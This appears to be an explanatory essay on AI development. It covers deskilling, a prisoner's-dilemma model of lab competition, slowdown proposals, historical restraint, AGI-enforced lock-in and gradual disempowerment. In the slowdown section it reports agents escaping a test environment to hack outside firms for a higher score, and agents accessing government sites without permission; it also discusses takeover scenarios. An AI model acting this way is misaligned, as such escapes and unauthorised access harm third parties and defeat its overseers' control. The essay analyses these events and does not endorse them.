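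People can also lose skills they no longer practise. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall.

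Randomised experiments have found similar effects on learning. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not work significantly faster, and they scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish school students an AI chatbot for practising mathematics. In a later exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the harm depends partly on how people design and use the tool.

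Some firms have reduced their reliance on AI without much trouble. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it began recruiting people again because the quality of service had suffered. It could do this because many people still knew how to do the job. A software firm could do the same today, but it would find it harder in twenty years if few new programmers had learned to work without AI. Builders at Vogtle struggled in a similar way after American utilities had gone decades without ordering reactors.

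## Competition between AI developers and the attempts to slow down

Competition does more than existing equipment to keep AI companies building more capable systems, since a company that stopped buying chips would be rid of most of them within several years. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly supported a slower pace, but their companies have continued to develop new models.

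### A game with five developers

Suppose five companies each have to decide whether to build a more powerful AI system. A company that builds one gains 3 points, but the extra danger lowers the result of all five companies, including the builder, by 1 point each. Building therefore improves a company's own result by 2 points, whatever the others do.

| Rivals that go ahead | Result of holding back | Result of going ahead |
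|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

If each company cares only about its own result, all five go ahead and each ends at −2, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

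More generally, suppose a company that goes ahead gains b but causes a loss of c to each of n companies, including itself. Each company benefits from going ahead if b is greater than c, but if they all do so, they all end up worse off when b is less than n × c. If b is 3 and c is 1, this happens only with at least four companies, because three would break even. Farmers on Cochrane's treadmill are in a similar position, since each gains by adopting a technique that lowers the price they all receive.

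An enforceable agreement removes the trap. If a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any company that goes ahead, going ahead leaves a company 1 worse off than holding back, so all five hold back. Agreements help much less when the obstacle is equipment that has already been paid for. The owner of the old coal plant in the earlier example keeps it open because running it costs less than replacing it, and a promise from other owners to close their plants would not change that.

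The agreement does not have to include everyone. If four companies hold back and the fifth goes ahead, the four end at −1, which is still better than the −2 they would get if all five went ahead. If two refuse, the other three end at −2 and gain nothing from the agreement. In both cases, each member could still gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so someone has to enforce it.

### Where the game may not fit

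Companies may disagree about the danger. Suppose one of the five thinks each new system lowers everyone's payoff by only 0.4. If all five go ahead, it expects to end at 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1, which is better than the 0 it would get from an agreement. That company is not trapped, and the others would have to persuade or overrule it. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented from the calls for a slowdown. Nvidia, however, profits from selling chips to the developers. Researchers disagree too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but that many others are sceptical.

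A company that expected to lose more than 3 by going ahead would stop even if nobody else did. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, similarly argued in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that the winner of a race to build uncontrollable AI, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, may be destroyed along with everyone else. If that is likely, competitors should each want to stay out, and competition keeps them in the race only if they underestimate the danger.

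How long a leading developer can slow down without losing its lead also depends on how far behind its nearest rival is. A leader that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says American frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability) are rarely more than a few months apart.

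Companies also copy one another's caution, which the game leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in the practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and accepts that it works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as well as towards better safety practices. Both effects are probably real, but companies can copy a safety practice much more easily than they can give up a lead.

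### Pledges, pauses and a voluntary accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The game predicts this decision because a company that holds back alone ends at −4.

The American government soon showed that it could stop a company from releasing a model. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These measures applied to finished models, so they did not directly slow the training of new ones.

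In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

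OpenAI then paused some of its own work. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. At the end of September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came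 out in November.

These pauses show that a company can hold back without an agreement, at least briefly. They are still consistent with the game, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. These consequences fall mainly on the company responsible, unlike the shared danger in the game.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published between OpenAI's two pauses, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. The first step, which Anthropic promised to take unilaterally, would let outsiders check whether companies were keeping their commitments. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without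 government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Rules meant to protect customers may therefore make it harder for companies to slow down together.

On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it included independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. President Trump also backed building data centres rapidly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no fine or other penalty that would make holding back the better choice, and Congress had passed no new law by early December.

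The companies made more proposals on 30 November. Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and for government power to block dangerous training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as a series of thresholds, where companies must prove their safeguards before crossing the next one.

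Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted more time to work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) and to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Some critics want Anthropic to do much more by itself. Earlier in November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic was warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The game partly supports this criticism. If one company holds back while four go ahead, its payoff falls from −2 to −4, but the payoff of each of the other four rises from −2 to −1,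 so the five are better off in total. A company that put the common interest first would therefore stop, unless it could reduce the danger more by staying in the race, as Amodei believes Anthropic can.

### How much time the proposals would gain

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The measures companies have taken so far would gain much less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

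The delay gains so little because competitors do not have to wait and Anthropic's other research continues, so pretraining can use better methods when it starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can give up much of its lead while barely delaying when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Amodei's main proposal for slowing research is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. This is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model and found that researchers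 would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last one, and the wait keeps researchers one model behind. Each stage then takes 20 per cent longer, so a year's progress takes a little over 14 months. If new models arrive more often, a fixed wait keeps researchers several models behind and slows them more.

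Limiting computing power would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that independent auditors check these disclosures, and that research on new capabilities get no more than 15 per cent of total computing power.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
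| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent limit on computing for capabilities research | Very rapid self-improvement | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

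All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent evidence for one another. The waiting-period estimates also assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. If progress is much slower than the model predicts, the delays will also differ. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, since a measure that restricts research continuously should cause more delay than one that postpones a single training run.

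Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison is fair if the danger is as near as Häggström believes. Lifland views this experiment more favourably because it lets a company practise a method that governments might later require for longer periods.

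The limit on computing also avoids much of the problem of money already sunk into equipment. In one example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The company still earns money from its chips, so it can pay its debts, provided customers want that much more computing. Larsen and Dean think even a year under the limit would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a stronger agreement.

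### Making an agreement hold

A limit needs a measurement that companies cannot easily manipulate. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements made after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter z would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

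Computing power is easier to audit, but auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other uses. Some work is both, since a company may improve a model by studying how customers use it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could help settle such cases. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Some opponents think the companies want regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would use the law to protect established firms. Large companies can afford risk assessments and audits, but the many firms that make small custom models may not be able to. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks had already dismissed the alarm in September. *Who Should Pace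 the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues for more regulation but opposes letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that the company asking for a slower race is currently in the lead.

The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, but a rule can suit a leading company and still reduce the danger. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have little reason to ask for either. Whether the plan would hurt small firms depends largely on how the law defines a frontier model, and a definition based on capability or computing power could exempt most of them.

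China is the hardest part of any agreement. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI would turn into military domination. Factories, energy and alliances also matter in a war. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, the country that built it might not be able to control it.

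Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. On this view, the United States should pause now to show it is serious and then try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei puts more weight on American legislation. The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take, and there is little evidence to settle it. The United States may be able to act alone if the research takes one year, but almost certainly not if it takes ten.

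China has shown more concern about AI than one might expect from the argument for racing. In November its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The White House has also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This suggests that Chinese officials would have their own reasons to discuss an agreement to slow down, though none of it amounts to one.

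### Have people held back before?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected roughly 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, in which people chose not to develop or use a technology, or gave it up. Grace's 2022 essay also lists many examples, including human cloning, some genetically modified foods and vaccines against strep A. Grace writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year.

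A list of abandoned technologies cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Many of the abandoned technologies were also not worth having. The American government spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961. The shielding was too heavy, and ordinary bombers could refuel in the air. Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, partly because of environmental protest, but Concorde, its British and French counterpart, never recovered its development costs. Cases like these are weak evidence about whether companies would give up a product that more than a billion people use.

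AI Impacts tried to deal with this problem by looking for "technological temptations", technologies that would have been valuable to the people who turned them down. Germany's working reactors meet this standard. So do challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have shortened the Covid pandemic, but regulators and scientists mostly rejected them on ethical grounds. People can evidently refuse something useful for moral reasons or out of fear. But Germany could import electricity and burn coal, and a country that refused challenge trials gave no rival a military advantage.

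Biological weapons are closer to AI in that respect. Most countries have banned them under a convention that opened for signature in 1972, and few governments seem to want them now. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, which is one reason proposals to slow AI focus so much on audits.

The pause in genetic engineering in the 1970s most resembles what Amodei calls pacing. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on safety rules, and the American government issued official guidelines in 1976. The pause ended when rules were ready. It was much easier to arrange than a slowdown in AI because only a few laboratories could do the work, public agencies funded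 most of it, and there were no products to sell yet.

A 2025 article in the *Review of International Studies* proposes that countries rarely regulate a technology together because cooperation is infeasible at an early stage and lock-in undermines it later. This is close to an international version of the Collingridge dilemma.

The theory describes a real difficulty, but it doesn't always hold. Asilomar shows that early restraint is possible, although scientists arranged it rather than governments. Governments have also cooperated after a technology was widely used. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though refrigerators and spray cans around the world relied on them. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

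AI now has some of the difficulties of both the early and late stages of a technology. Experts still disagree about how dangerous it is, but companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. It also has no obvious substitute. However, only a few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on chips from even fewer suppliers. Governments could therefore monitor most of the work more easily than a secret biology laboratory.

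### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI would also postpone its benefits. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.3 billion people. On this crude comparison, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400.

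People who take the danger seriously will think that condition is easily met. Sceptics can reply that a delay might not lower the risk. The extra time is useful only if researchers can learn something from it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have much more to study.

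A badly designed pause could increase the danger. If companies stopped training while chips and algorithms kept improving, their models' capabilities could jump further and less predictably when training resumed. A pause that applied only to careful companies would also give less careful ones the lead.

Nuclear power is a warning about regulation that lasts too long. Devanney saw American reactor rules as a ratchet, easier to tighten than to loosen, and AI rules could work the same way. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the waiting period substantially, and an official who shortened it would be blamed for any accident that followed.

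One way to prevent this is to state in advance when a restriction will end. Pachocki's proposed limits would last until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. That milestone would need to be difficult enough for the limits to offer meaningful protection, but still achievable so that the limits don't become permanent.

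## Could advanced AI make its consequences permanent?

The case for slowing AI development is much stronger if some of its effects are permanent. Spent nuclear fuel and carbon dioxide will outlast every present government, but people can still bury the fuel and could, in principle, remove the carbon dioxide from the air. Some researchers think advanced AI could produce a more complete lock-in, because AI systems could keep an arrangement in place and stop anyone from changing it.

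### What would count as permanent

Economists usually call something locked in when leaving it costs too much. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, instead defines a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run future, previously notably uncertain, has far fewer likely outcomes. Human extinction is one example. Another would be one of two rival countries gaining lasting control of the world, even if the winner's system of government kept changing.

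In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition available but prefers a different term. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which excludes a dictator who could give up power but never wants to. MacAskill considers such cases central. There is also no clear line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path dependence.

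MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. Warming from carbon dioxide lasts for more than a thousand years, but that would be a small share of civilisation's lifetime if it survives for millions of years.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

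The main argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. MacAskill imagines a single state or alliance that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could do this in four steps, each with technical and political conditions.

| Step | Technical condition | Political condition |
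|---|---|---|
| Train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it | It keeps that aim in situations its developers never imagined | Those in power agree on the text and on who trains the AGI |
| Give it the power to enforce the constitution | Military and police systems obey the constitution and resist hacking | No rival is strong enough to refuse |
| Store copies of its weights in several places | The copies stay accurate and secure | Nobody has the authority to change or delete them all |
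| Reload the original to check its successors | It can understand a changed world and notice subtle changes in systems that have learned more | Whoever controls the successors accepts its verdict |

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Storing the copies is the easiest part. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given piece of data, and the errors are independent, the chance that two or more out of three copies are wrong is

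3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A computer that follows the majority would therefore make a mistake about once in 3,400 cases. With seven copies, it would make one about once in 3 million cases. But voting does not help if every copy has the same fault. If training gave the AGI a slightly wrong idea of a fair election, all its copies would share that idea.

Checking the successors is harder because an AGI has to keep learning about the world, which might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest reloading several copies of the original, briefing each one differently and having them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, a cautious institution could avoid the question, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology so that fewer such questions came up. Perfect stability might therefore require stagnation, which would make it less attractive to the people who have to choose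 it.

The first step is the least certain, because current alignment methods are imperfect, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed. Finnveden and colleagues expect alignment to be easier for a dominant institution than for today's companies, because it would need only AI of roughly human ability and, without competitors, could test it very slowly and at great expense. They think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

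They also warn that if alignment remains unsolved, the world will probably not carry on as before. Developers who kept building more capable systems could permanently lose control to them, even though nobody would have chosen that outcome.

### Death, designed beings and concentrated power

Leaders have died and their successors have changed course. Digital minds would not age, and AI might help doctors greatly extend human lives. This may make less difference than it seems, because an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years without ageing.

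New generations also bring new values. Parents can influence their children's beliefs but cannot choose them, whereas developers may be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI, so one generation could pass on its moral views unchanged, including its mistakes. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to be loyal would not need to monitor them.

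Concentrated power would also remove competition from other countries, another source of change. But lock-in might not need a single ruler. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both parties come to regret them.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could secure permanent control without having the technology for it at the start. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers use a short period of control to secure a longer one. They might first secure ten years in power, use those years to secure another 20, and then use those to secure another 40. Finnveden and colleagues had similarly noted that an institution could become more stable gradually and spread the cost over time.

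Whether this works depends on the risk of losing power at each stage. The table compares a constant risk of 10 per cent per stage with one that starts at 10 per cent and halves at each later stage.

| Stages completed | Total years in power | Chance of getting this far, constant risk | Chance of getting this far, halving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
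| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk halves at each stage, the chance of staying in power never falls below about 81 per cent. Even if the risk stays constant, the rulers have a 12 per cent chance of lasting over 10 million years, because each stage is twice as long as the one before. But both columns assume that rulers can keep doubling their time in power, which is the hard part. Hitler's regime, for example, lasted 12 years, although he wanted a "Thousand-Year Reich".

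If rulers can start a process that leads to permanent power, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to stay in power for ever. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process.

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a benign version, in which the country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then decide whether it needed another month, and so on until it had thought carefully enough. One reader replied that rulers have a constant motive to extend their power, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about pausing. The reader added that another of MacAskill's examples, a series of ever longer temporary constitutions, could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

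### An estimate of how much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. If three equally important, independent coin tosses decided how good the future would be, and one of them happened this century, the variance would fall by a third, with two tosses still to come. MacAskill thinks most of the expected fall will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

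Any answer to this question is a judgement, because nobody can observe the range of possible futures. It depends partly on how soon AI transforms research. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) will start within ten years. He is "not very confident" that events such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

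### Would the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade, or "wash out". History seems to support this, since empires, religions and laws have changed constantly. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Past change therefore does not guarantee future change, though the comparison is not evidence that history will settle.

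Some effects last a surprisingly long time. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. This is evidence that effects don't always fade quickly, but we can infer little from it about whether they could last millions of years.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them and still change their values. Software does not die either, but it often stops working properly as the systems around it change. Checking successors against a stored original is meant to prevent this kind of drift, though nobody has yet run an institution that way.

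Hanson also doubted that one power would take over the world, since this seemed to require a single AI to leap far ahead of all the others. He thought rivals could upset any political arrangement, and that even a ruler of the whole Earth would probably meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years. MacAskill answers that an arrangement could survive its rivals if defence is much easier than attack. For example, if settlers could easily defend whole star systems, the way those systems were first divided might last indefinitely. Whether defence will be that much easier depends on weapons nobody has invented, so it is hard to know who is right.

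Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that preserve a variety of values. The same criticism applies to the constitution example, which assumes that one power already dominates, and much of the danger comes from that political condition. Hanson adds that a central authority strong enough to prevent bad lock-in could also cause it.

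There is also no comparable case in history. If the yearly risk of failure were constant, as in the earlier calculation for nuclear deterrence, an institution would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk were no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. No government has existed long enough to show that it is anywhere near that reliable. Computer engineers can store data with very low error rates, but institutions, unlike stored data, face opponents. Holden Karnofsky described his earlier treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. Finnveden and colleagues have since given a much more detailed argument, but it mostly concerns what AGI would make feasible rather than how likely people are to do it.

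### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. Voters and customers can influence these systems deliberately, but people also have influence because the systems depend on their work and thought. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this influence, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

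A government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages would lose 8 per cent of its revenue if a bad policy drove a tenth of workers to leave the country. If AI companies paid most of the tax and wages supplied only 5 per cent, it would lose 0.5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

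Competition would push institutions in this direction. A firm that required human approval for every decision might lose to one that let AI decide, and a country with the same requirement might lose ground to its rivals. This resembles Cochrane's treadmill, except that people would be giving up influence to avoid falling behind. Attempts to fix one problem could also worsen another. State support would help people who had lost their wages, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

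Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay rich but have little say in where society goes, or might eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the consequences of advanced AI would be permanent only if people lost their influence and had no realistic means of getting it back. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to fear that people could not regain it. Governments have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, but automated forces might not refuse.

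The main objection, raised in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners, who can pay truthful AI advisers to protect their interests. Power would then become concentrated among a few people instead of being lost by everyone. The essay's guess is that cases in which all humans lose control despite well-aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

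This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people without much capital. Owners of capital may lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Giving everyone a personal AI representative might help, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it would not be enough, because states and corporations pursue goals of their own.

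*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions are as well aligned with people as the argument requires. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political conflict, and so show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition.

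Germany's anti-nuclear movement shows that public opposition can end the use of a valuable technology. But it worked through protest and elections, and the government had to take the movement's supporters seriously. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, similar resistance to AI would be most likely to succeed while governments and companies still need people's work.
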